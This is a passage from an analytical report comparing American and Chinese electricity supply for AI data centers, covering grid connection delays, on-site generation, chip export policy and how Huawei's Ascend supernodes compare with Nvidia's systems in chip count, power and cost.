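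The same method can be applied to the Chinese additions. Official figures for 2024 show about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind, which leaves 72 GW of other plants, mostly burning coal or gas. Counting that remainder at the coal factor gives:

0.13 × 277 + 0.34 × 80 + 0.84 × 72 ≈ 124 GW

By this measure, China added less than a third of the headline 429 GW. The figure is rough because PJM's factors reflect American weather and demand, and would be different for Chinese plants.

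The discount also shrinks the American additions, which CSIS reports included 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind in 2024.

| Wind and solar added in 2024 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full output | 357 GW | 35 GW | 10 to 1 |
| At PJM's factors | 63 GW | 5.6 GW | 11 to 1 |

Installed capacity therefore overstates the absolute gap between the two countries' wind and solar additions, but not the ratio. Even after the correction, China was adding far more of both.

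Most of this power does not go to AI. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), the electricity analyst David Fishman says that China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's annual consumption. Germany uses about 500 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what all American data centers used in 2023. Factories, homes and vehicles account for much of China's growth, so the 429 GW should not be counted as spare capacity for AI accelerators.

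Fishman also said that China has at least twice the capacity it needs, while American grids typically keep a margin of about 15 percent. The two margins may not be comparable, because American planners discount wind and solar and he did not explain how he counted them. His claim that China welcomes data centers to use up excess supply is more relevant. AI needs little power relative to the size of China's grid. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for nearly all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 is about a quarter of the effective capacity that China added in 2024.

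OpenAI's target is hard to judge for the same reason. By PJM's factors, 100 GW would count as 13 GW if it were all solar and 78 GW if it were all gas. CSIS, using data from SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 80 GW of data center capacity could open in America by 2030, or roughly 16 GW a year over five years. If the target were met entirely with gas, one year's new plants would cover nearly all five years of that growth. If it were met entirely with solar, they would not cover even one year of it. The target makes more sense for the economy as a whole, since factories and electric vehicles also need more power. OpenAI had its own interest in expanding the power supply, having agreed with Oracle that July to develop 4.5 GW of data centers.

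These factors partly support the administration's preference for gas and nuclear, since a gigawatt of gas counts for as much as six gigawatts of solar. But solar and batteries are quicker to build, and companies want a mix. Meta's planned 2 GW data center in Louisiana combines gas plants with 1.5 GW of solar.

### Bills, local opposition and exemptions

Roytburg reported that data centers added at least $15 a month to a typical Ohio household's electricity bill in the summer of 2025. A data center can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for its own electricity, because its demand drives up the price of generation for everyone and may require new lines whose cost the utility spreads across its customers. The 2026 pledge was meant to address this complaint.

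Residents also object to pollution, water use and secrecy. The Southern Environmental Law Center told Plautz and Marshall that people across the South wanted more information about AI's demands on infrastructure, and that the Action Plan could leave them with less. The plan suggested a nationwide permit for work affecting wetlands and waterways that would not require developers to notify the government before construction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group that usually favors deregulation, worried instead that federal agencies would take over a build-out it thought private companies should direct.

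Competition with China is a reason to want electricity sooner, but it does not show that a particular environmental rule is delaying it. Fishman attributes China's electricity surplus to decades of state investment ahead of demand, including in projects the government knows may fail. He said American investors usually want their money back within three to five years, which is too soon for many power projects. An exemption from environmental review would not change how soon investors want to be repaid. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues would give data centers a faster review only in return for something such as clean energy, grid investment or tax commitments.

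Trump has also used China to cast doubt on opponents of construction. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Trump*, he said that "a lot of people" thought the resistance was "China-oriented" and that China was spending heavily to discourage building. Residents would have reasons to object to higher bills and noisy turbines without any foreign campaign.

Opposition to data centers reached Texas in 2026. In August the state paused grid approvals for them, and voters later elected a governor who, according to a Fortune headline, had vowed a data center freeze. Texas matters more than most states because CSIS expects Texas and Virginia to host 34 percent of American data center capacity in 2030. Easy permits and fast grid connections had also made Texas the usual alternative to crowded Virginia.

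Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American project takes about 24 months from approval until its chips are running, and they credit places like Texas for much of that speed. In their ranking of ten countries by the value of a new data center, the United States comes second to the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. China is not among the ten, so the ranking measures how easily America could lose projects to countries such as Canada or India. That was also the worry in 2024, before officials began comparing American power plants with China's.

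### Building power while selling chips

The Trump administration loosened restrictions on chip sales to China during the same months in which it promised more electricity at home. It reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, the same month it released its AI Action Plan. In December, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, and within days he boasted that AI plants would power themselves.

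The Action Plan covers electricity and chip export controls in separate chapters and does not connect them. The chapter on infrastructure calls for more electricity generation to run AI. The chapter on international policy describes denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security, and it proposes tracking the location of chips and extending export controls to more components of chipmaking machines. The plan does not suggest that a power shortage at home makes it safer to sell chips abroad.

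Officials justified the chip sales to China on grounds other than electricity. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and he and Bessent described the H20 sales as part of a trade bargain. Huang and ITIF made the electricity argument. But the same officials handled both electricity and chip export policy. Lutnick's Commerce Department licenses chip exports and was also put in charge of financial support for data centers. David Sacks, who promoted the Action Plan as a way to win the AI race, lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips.

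The two policies conflict. If American buyers lack the electricity to run more chips, America gives up little by selling chips to China, but it gives up more with every new powered data center it builds. The amount of power involved is small. The January 2026 rule allows roughly 787,500 H200s by IFP's estimate, and if Nvidia made all of them new, they would displace up to about 590,000 B200s. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 2 kilowatts for each of its Blackwell chips, based on figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that rate, the displaced B200s would need about 1.2 GW, little more than Microsoft says it adds worldwide in a quarter.

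## How soon the American power limit can ease

Builders can put up an AI data center much faster than a utility can connect it to the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that a site drawing a gigawatt (GW) can take two years or less to build. SemiAnalysis counted about 200 megawatts (MW) of cooling equipment at xAI's second Memphis site less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse. Connecting to the grid in the busiest American markets takes more than six years, according to S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026). Yet the largest developers still find electricity. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*).

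### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power. Engineers then study how the new load would change flows across the network and which lines and substations would need strengthening. Dominion Energy, the utility for northern Virginia, had 70 GW of requests waiting in April 2026, according to S&P Global, three times as much as in early 2025. Developers may never build the sites for much of this power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) points out that a developer used to need only a few million dollars to secure a grid connection and sell the site at a quick profit.

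New power plants wait for a similar study. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Many projects fail even after the study. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) reports that about 24 GW of projects in PJM's region have collapsed since 2020 after signing connection agreements, more than half of them gas. The main causes were refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. In June 2026 federal regulators approved a faster track in which PJM studies a plant in about ten months, but the owner must still wait for equipment.

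Gas turbines and the transformers that raise a plant's output to transmission voltage now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A gas plant therefore takes at least four years instead of two. The most efficient kind, the combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a steam turbine, takes four to six. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028. Energy Risk's *US power markets grapple with surging AI demand* reports that some analysts expect turbines ordered now to arrive in the early 2030s, which would be too late to help this decade.

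The data center also needs large transformers and high-voltage breakers. If these are late, a utility that promised 500 MW for 2027 may move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. Utilities also have old equipment to replace. *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026) reports that 55 percent of the smaller transformers on local distribution networks are more than 33 years old. New long-distance transmission lines take even longer, and Ontiveros and his colleagues do not expect many before the 2030s.

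Construction workers are scarce as well. Holbrook and colleagues expect the data center boom to cause a shortfall of 288,000 workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to fit their high-pressure parts, and the country has only about 10,200.

A site with a finished connection still needs enough generation in its region. Grid planners define headroom as the capacity they can count on minus peak demand and a safety reserve. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that American headroom is close to zero and will be negative by 2027. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 ended about 6.5 GW short of its target. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett 2026) argues instead that America has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to where they need it. Both claims can be true, because planners measure headroom at the peak and most grids have spare capacity for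 the rest of the year.

### Cutting use at peak hours

A data center that uses less electricity in those few hours can connect without a new power plant. Suppose a grid can deliver 100 GW. Its existing customers use more than 90 GW in only 55 hours a year, and in those hours they exceed 90 GW by 4 GW on average. New data centers drawing a constant 10 GW would overload the grid during those hours, so their owners would have to give up:

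55 × 4 = 220 gigawatt-hours a year

At full load all year, the data centers would use 10 × 8,760 = 87,600 gigawatt-hours, so they would give up 0.25 percent of that. Researchers at Duke University applied this reasoning to American grids and found that they could take on 76 GW of new load if that load gave up the same 0.25 percent. Ostrovsky (2026) repeats the figure in *What you need to know about AI energy use* and notes that it is close to what American AI might need in 2030.

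The estimate covers only total demand and total capacity, so it does not show that a line can carry the power to a particular site. The gain also shrinks with each additional gigawatt, which requires longer and deeper cuts.

Even if data centers give up only a little power over a year, they can face deep cuts at the peak. In the example, the new data centers must give up 40 percent of their power on average over the 55 hours, and all of it if existing customers' demand reaches 100 GW. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia design reduced a data center's consumption by 25 percent during grid stress without interrupting critical work. The owners would have to cover the rest by pausing work or using batteries and backup generators. Ostrovsky says data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

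Rules have been another obstacle, because utilities traditionally plan for every customer to draw its full load when the grid is most strained. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, approved two alternatives in June 2026. A data center can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its consumption when lines are congested, or it can build its own generation and accept a cap on what it takes from the grid, such as 100 MW for a 1,000 MW site. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but doubt that it will spread quickly under current contracts and regulations.

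### What an AI company can pay for power

In December 2025 Epoch AI published an essay arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

The argument can be checked for a single H200, which needs 1.5 kilowatts including overhead, or 13,140 kilowatt-hours a year. The Institute for Progress put the median rent for an H200 at about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025. According to Ostrovsky, the average American electricity price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000.

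| One H200 running all year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent at $4.00 an hour | $35,040 |
| Electricity at 15 to 20 cents | $1,970 to $2,630 |
| Electricity as a share of rent | 6 to 7.5 percent |
| Rent lost for each month of delay | $2,920 |

If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the owner spends $7,500 a year on it, and electricity makes up 21 to 26 percent of the combined cost of chip and power. That share falls once the owner also pays for servers, networking and the building, and large users usually get cheaper electricity than the average customer. A long delay still costs more than expensive electricity, as Phillips-Robins and his colleagues found for a whole data center. Doubling the electricity price would add $7,900 to $10,500 over the chip's life, or about three to four months of rent. An operator with chips in storage should therefore accept the doubled price if it gets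 the site running half a year sooner.

A company can also buy its own power plant. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $7,500 for the 1.5 kilowatts in this example. The chip earns that much in less than three months, before fuel costs. They claim that a leading AI company could recover the cost in 20 days, because a gigawatt used to run models for customers can bring in $100 billion a year. That must be the best case, because large American AI data centers already use about 10 GW and would earn $1 trillion a year at that rate, many times what AI companies take in.

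The rent for chips may also fall, since it is high partly because compute is scarce. An operator that signs a 15-year contract for expensive power may earn much less from its chips after three years.

### Generating power on site

IFP argued in 2024 that on-site generation, usually called behind-the-meter power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter, was the most viable way to power very large sites soon. The industry has since adopted it. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI data centers, but they expected on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of the year. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts and has promoted on-site power since 2025, so its account of the delays is more credible than its optimism about the technology.

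Buyers took most of the available gas turbines early, and the first open slots are now after 2030. Many buyers have switched to reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a truck engine and come in units of about 0.5 to 20 MW. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 of them for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Utilities want these engines less than they want turbines, and manufacturers are expanding production. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

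Money alone does less to increase the supply of turbines in the short run. In one resale, the buyer of a turbine delivery slot paid 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included. The buyer got a turbine sooner, but the resale did not add to the number available. Some orders come from speculators who have no data center to power.

Air permits limit the size of a plant as well as its opening date. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally faces a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour for engines with pollution controls:

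250 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh ≈ 241 US tons

A gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times the limit. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the limit is 25 tons, which a plant of about 26 MW would reach. Developers therefore choose their state carefully. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis site just across the border in Mississippi, which allowed trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed turbines.

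Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into most of these problems. Its developer applied for two gas plants, each designed to stay just under 250 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. The state's supreme court still halted the permit proceedings in August. The pipeline that was due to bring gas that month had no approved route, and Holbrook and her colleagues expect no gas before April 2027.

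Fuel cells can be much quicker elsewhere. Texas authorized a proposed 560 MW plant in less than a month, and building one requires no boilermakers. But a site without a grid connection has to absorb its own swings in demand. At xAI's first site, the chips' power consumption jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and the company added large batteries. Fuel cells use supercapacitors to absorb these swings. Project Jupiter might need about 1.6 GW of fuel cells, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

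Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or air permits. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small site in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. That rate would mean about 70 hours without power a year, compared with about six on an average American grid. Some AI companies would accept this. Many of Meta's newest AI data centers aim for only 99 percent and have no backup generators, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Size is the harder problem, because a gigawatt site needs at least 80 times as much power, plus land for the panels and enough batteries to run overnight.

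Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Microsoft has backed the restart of a closed plant, but Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* reports that a new conventional plant takes about a decade and that nobody has built a small modular reactor in the United States. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas and is due to receive the full amount by 2032. The deal doesn't add to the state's supply, because the plant already serves the grid.

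### Year by year to 2030

The estimate below is this report's own calculation from several groups' forecasts, so its dates are rough. It compares new demand for power with what the grid and on-site plants can supply.

Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. If the annual gain rises steadily from 15 to 20 GW, the grid will add 87.5 GW from 2026 through 2030. With PJM's target reserve of 20 percent, that capacity can serve about 73 GW of new peak demand (87.5 / 1.2).

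The lower case for demand uses a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported by Energy Risk, of 90 GW of growth by 2030, including 59 GW from data centers. The higher case uses Ostrovsky's projection that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. About 10 GW of that is already running, according to Epoch AI data cited in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Adding the remaining 90 GW to Wood Mackenzie's 31 GW for all other users gives 121 GW of growth in the higher case.

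The grid would then fall short by 17 GW in the lower case and 48 GW in the higher one. In the table, demand grows by the same amount each year. On-site power starts from the 3 GW expected at the end of 2026 and doubles every year. Doubling is the slowest pace that fits the several years of "triple-digit growth" that Holbrook and her colleagues forecast.

| End of year | Grid shortfall, lower demand | Grid shortfall, higher demand | On-site power running | Tighter limit in America |
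|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 GW | 12 GW | 3 GW | Probably chips and memory |
| 2027 | 10 GW | 22 GW | 6 GW | Uncertain, shifting to power |
| 2028 | 13 GW | 32 GW | 12 GW | Probably power |
| 2029 | 16 GW | 41 GW | 24 GW | Power only if demand is high |
| 2030 | 17 GW | 48 GW | 48 GW | Probably chips |

On these assumptions, power stops being the tighter national limit between early 2029 and the end of 2030, most likely in 2029. The entry for 2026 is based on the companies' reports of scarce components rather than the arithmetic, which leaves out the little spare power that remained. Power could become the tighter limit again in 2027 or 2028, when the spare power is gone, few new gas plants have opened and new memory factories have begun production. If memory stays scarce, fewer chips will need power and this may never happen.

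The demand forecasts are unstable. In August 2025, *Scaling Intelligence*, by the American electricity research institute EPRI, projected that American AI's power demand could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky's figure for the same year was about twice that. The sites that Epoch AI tracks individually add up to only about 35 GW by the end of the decade, according to Banyan Hill, but that count leaves out unannounced projects.

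Flexible demand could do the most to ease the limit sooner. A quarter of the Duke estimate is 19 GW, enough to cover the shortfall in the lower case every year without any on-site plants. Better chips also reduce the effect of a power shortage. By Epoch AI's count, computing capacity at the largest single site has doubled every seven months, while power at the largest site has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing per watt rises about 43 percent a year, so American compute can keep growing even where the electricity supply doesn't.

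The power limit would ease later if on-site power grew more slowly. Holbrook and her colleagues expect Texas to host more on-site power than any other state, so a freeze on data centers there would matter more than one elsewhere. If on-site power grew by 60 percent a year instead of doubling, it would reach about 20 GW at the end of 2030. In the lower case, the shortfall would then last until 2030, and in the higher case, the country would still lack more than half of what it needed.

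## How far cheap electricity makes up for weaker chips

American companies are buying engines and fuel cells to make up for a shortage of grid power. Jensen Huang thinks Chinese companies can use plentiful electricity to make up for weaker chips. With so much energy, he told Dwarkesh Patel, "they just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm." Whether this works depends on three quantities that his argument doesn't separate: how much work a chip does, how much it does per watt, and how many chips there are to connect.

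### What electricity can replace

Suppose an operator wants an amount of compute C, using chips that each have performance q and need power w, including overhead. Then:

chips needed = C / q

power needed = (C / q) × w

The power each chip draws, w, appears only in the second line. Cheap electricity therefore makes a power-hungry chip acceptable, but it does not reduce the number of chips. The difference shows up when an operator replaces 100,000 good chips with three worse alternatives:

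| Chip | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original chip, 1.5 kW | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| Same performance, twice the power | 100,000 | 300 MW |
| Half the performance, half the power | 200,000 | 150 MW |
| Half the performance, same power | 200,000 | 300 MW |

A country with plenty of electricity and few chips could use chips that need twice the power to do the same work. But electricity, however cheap it is, can't make up for chips that do half the work.

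Cheap electricity can still make up for some missing chips. An operator with cheap power can keep running old accelerators that an American competitor would unplug to make room for new ones. The operator can also use more power for faster connections between chips, as Huawei does.

### Huawei's systems and Nvidia's

Huawei does not claim that its chips match Nvidia's. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei's answer is the SuperPoD, or supernode, a group of cabinets whose chips work as one computer.

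The CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system delivers about 300 petaflops (1 petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers, against about 180 for Nvidia's. It draws 4.1 times as much power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the energy per operation at 2.3 times Nvidia's.

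By 2026 both companies had newer systems. Huawei lists an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with up to 1,024 Ascend 950DT chips. Each cabinet holds 64 chips and draws about 100 kilowatts. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 again has 72 chips in one rack. The last column below uses the companies' specifications for these systems.

| Huawei's system as a multiple of Nvidia's | CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 and Vera Rubin NVL72 |
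|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 | 14.2 |
| 16-bit performance | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit performance | not comparable | 0.75 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Power | 4.1 | about 9 |

In both years Huawei's system had 1.7 times the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's, but it went from needing about five times as many chips to needing 14 times as many. The 2026 power figure understates Huawei's power use relative to Nvidia's because it counts only the compute cabinets, while Nvidia's 2.5 kilowatts per chip comes from a complete 100-megawatt site.

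Both companies contributed to the change. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's Rubin does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit work as the Blackwell chip in the GB200 and 3.5 times as much 8-bit work. Huawei's new chip, the 950DT, does about 38 percent less 16-bit work than the 910C. McGuire noticed this decline in Huawei's plans and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make good chips in quantity. The 950DT has faster links than the 910C and supports 8-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks. TrendForce cites reports that Huawei would make the 950DT with an enhanced SMIC process called N+3, so "7nm" may no longer describe the newest Ascends exactly.

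The product is also smaller than the one Xu announced. He promised 8,192 chips in one SuperPoD, with 144 gigabytes of memory per chip, and Huawei was still advertising that system in early 2026, according to AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing at MWC* (2026). The specifications now list 1,024 chips with 96 gigabytes each, and *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) also describes a 1,024-chip machine. The original version would have filled 160 cabinets. A planned Nvidia system with slightly more 4-bit performance would fill five, according to Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*.

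Huawei's next system should narrow the gap with Nvidia somewhat. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* describes the Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips and twice the 8-bit performance per chip. Moving the optical parts closer to the processors would save more than 550 kilowatts per system, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei has moved the first Ascend 960 chip up from late 2027 to the first quarter.

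### Matching a 100-megawatt American site

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. The number of Huawei Ascend 950DTs needed to match it depends on what the site is used for. The calculation below divides Nvidia's totals for the site by Huawei's figures for one cabinet, then adds an assumed 30 percent to the Huawei cabinets' power to cover networking cabinets, cooling and losses.

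| What China matches | Total at the American site | Ascend 950DT chips | Ascends per Rubin | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 160,000 petaflops | 329,000 | 8.2 | 670 MW |
| 8-bit performance | 700,000 petaflops | 762,000 | 19 | 1,550 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 800,000 terabytes a second | 200,000 | 5 | 410 MW |
| Memory capacity | 12,000 terabytes | 125,000 | 3.1 | 250 MW |

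China can supply the electricity. By a rough estimate, it added 124 gigawatts of effective capacity in 2024, and even 1,550 MW is little more than 1 percent of that. The chips are much harder to find. China's own high-bandwidth memory would have been enough to complete 250,000 accelerators in 2025. Matching one American site on 16-bit work would take more than that, and matching it on 8-bit work would take three times as many.

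Huang's answer that Chinese companies "use twice as many" chips is about right if the comparison is with Nvidia's H200, since Huawei's 950DT has 46 percent of the H200's 8-bit performance. But American companies are now installing Nvidia's faster Rubin chips, and matching those would take more than twice as many 950DTs.

These are peak figures, and how much of the peak an operator gets depends on software. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, rather than the nearly 80 percent expected from its specifications. If the 950DT fell short by the same proportion, the number of chips needed would rise from 329,000 to about 430,000.

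Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from more than 300 a year earlier. At 300 petaflops each, 1,000 of them provide 300,000 petaflops, less than two 100-megawatt Nvidia sites provide. They would need only about 560 MW before cooling, so a lack of electricity can't explain the low total. The count excludes Ascend chips installed in ordinary servers.

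### When many weak chips share one job

Chips that share a job have to exchange results as they go. Suppose a cluster of strong chips spends 0.9 seconds of each training step on arithmetic and 0.1 seconds exchanging results. A larger cluster of weak chips with the same total arithmetic speed also needs 0.9 seconds for the arithmetic. If its exchange takes 0.3 seconds because more chips take part, each step lasts 1.2 seconds instead of one, and the weak cluster does a sixth less work than the strong one in the same time.

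Huawei has put most of its effort into this problem. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that when a chip communicates with another server in the system instead of within its own, bandwidth falls by less than 3 percent and latency rises by less than a microsecond. That supports Huang's point that Huawei is a networking company. But this fast network only connects chips within one supernode. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a separate network between supernodes, and a job on 329,000 chips would have to communicate across more than 300 of the largest Atlas 950 systems.

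The fast links also use more power and make the system less reliable. Copper cables can join at most two cabinets, according to Xu, so Huawei uses optical links, which reach farther but fail more often. The CloudMatrix 384 needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Dylan Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia designed a similar machine with 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They think the design makes more sense in China, where power is plentiful. Xu says Huawei has since made its optical links 100 times more reliable and can switch to a spare path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault.

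Using more chips also means more frequent failures. If each chip fails on average once every h hours, a job that uses N chips loses one every h/N hours. If h were 50,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a job on 40,000 chips would lose one every 75 minutes, and a job on 329,000 chips would lose one every nine minutes. Engineers limit the damage by saving the model's state often and keeping spare chips ready, but both take up computing capacity. According to AAP, Huawei says that larger clusters often have lower utilization and frequent training interruptions. It says its supernodes address this, but a public failure rate for Ascend clusters would be better evidence.

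Chinese engineers can do more to remove the software limit than any other. Xu said customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and he promised to make most of CANN, Huawei's programming platform, open source by the end of that year.

### Running models and training them

Combining many weak chips works best for running a trained model, because users' requests are largely independent of one another. A thousand supernodes can serve a thousand groups of users without exchanging any data.

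The speed at which each system can read its memory still matters. When a model runs, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that takes mostly arithmetic. In the next stage, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and have to read much of the model from memory for each step, so memory bandwidth is often the limit. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and Rubin's delivers 19.2, a gap of about five times. Dwarkesh Patel had guessed almost ten. Because the gap in 8-bit arithmetic is much larger, at 19 times, decode is a relatively good use for Huawei's chips.

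Huawei's engineers tested the CloudMatrix 384 on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943 tokens a second while keeping each user's wait below 50 milliseconds per token. When the engineers lowered that limit to 15 milliseconds, generation fell to 538 tokens a second because the chips had to serve fewer users at once. Per unit of peak computing performance, the system produced more tokens than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results.

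The tests are good evidence that large groups of Ascends can run a leading Chinese model efficiently. But the comparison divides by peak performance, so it does not reflect the chips' weakness, and it does not account for electricity. The tests also came from the manufacturer, whose engineers wrote special software for this model.

Training is harder, because every chip works on the same model and has to keep in step with the others. Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE. The model has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but uses only 39 billion for each token. A common rule of thumb gives the computation that such a model needs:

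training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training the model on an assumed 15 trillion tokens would take 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen CloudMatrix 384 systems, with 6,144 chips in total, could finish in about four weeks if they achieved 30 percent of their peak performance. China therefore has enough chips to train a model of this size.

Training the largest models would take far more chips. Nvidia illustrates Rubin's performance with a model of 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. If that model used the same share of its parameters for each token as Pangu does, training it would take about 93 times as much computation as training Pangu. Finishing in a month would require roughly 1,400 CloudMatrix systems, or more than 500,000 chips, working together at the same efficiency. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 such systems, but they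 are spread among many customers.

Larger Chinese-made clusters are appearing. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the computer maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which it calls China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI cards. The exhibition shows that Sugon can build such a machine, but a finished model trained on it would be better evidence that so many chips can work together for weeks.

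### What Chinese operators pay for power

In late 2025, the newsletter writer ruima published a translated Weijin Research analysis in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. According to the analysis, industrial electricity in inland provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30 percent less than on the coast. Subsidies for data centers that use domestic chips in the national computing hubs bring the price below 0.4 yuan (about 5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 9.1 cents for American industry.

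By Weijin's figures, the CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.31 times as much energy per operation as the GB200 NVL72. The electricity for each operation therefore costs:

2.31 × 5.6 / 9.1 ≈ 1.4 times the American amount

Even the subsidized price doesn't make up for the chips' inefficiency, and the gap has grown. In the 16-bit matching example, the Chinese site needs 6.7 times as much power as the American one, so its electricity costs about four times as much, roughly $330 million a year compared with $80 million. Cheap electricity still makes weak chips affordable to run, though this helps only companies that have them. Such a company could bear the extra $250 million a year, since Phillips-Robins and his colleagues valued a 100-megawatt American data center at about $10 billion over its life.

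Many Chinese companies may not get the low electricity price. Weijin puts a large cloud company's electricity bill for a one-gigawatt data center at 8 to 9 billion yuan a year. At full load, such a site would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which implies a price of about one yuan, or 14 cents, per kilowatt-hour. Either the bill includes other charges, or electricity is far cheaper in the subsidized hubs than in the places where big companies run most of their computers.

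The subsidy also favors Huawei over Nvidia, because it goes to data centers that use domestic chips. An imported H200 needs less electricity than a Huawei chip for the same work, but its owner might pay more per kilowatt-hour.

### Are the empty data centers suitable?

Huang did not say how many empty, powered data centers China has, where they are, or what kind of computers they were built for. A data center may be empty because its owner can't get chips or because the building can't hold the chips that are available.

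An Atlas 950 cabinet needs liquid cooling and about 100 kilowatts. It weighs 1,700 kilograms on a base of 0.84 square meters, or about two tonnes per square meter. As an illustration, a hall built for 1,000 ordinary server racks at 8 kilowatts each has 8 megawatts, enough for at most 80 Atlas cabinets with 5,120 chips. The owner would first have to install liquid cooling and check that the floor can bear the weight. The older CloudMatrix 384 averages about 35 kilowatts per rack, which is easier to fit into an existing building but still more than four times the 8 kilowatts per rack in this example.

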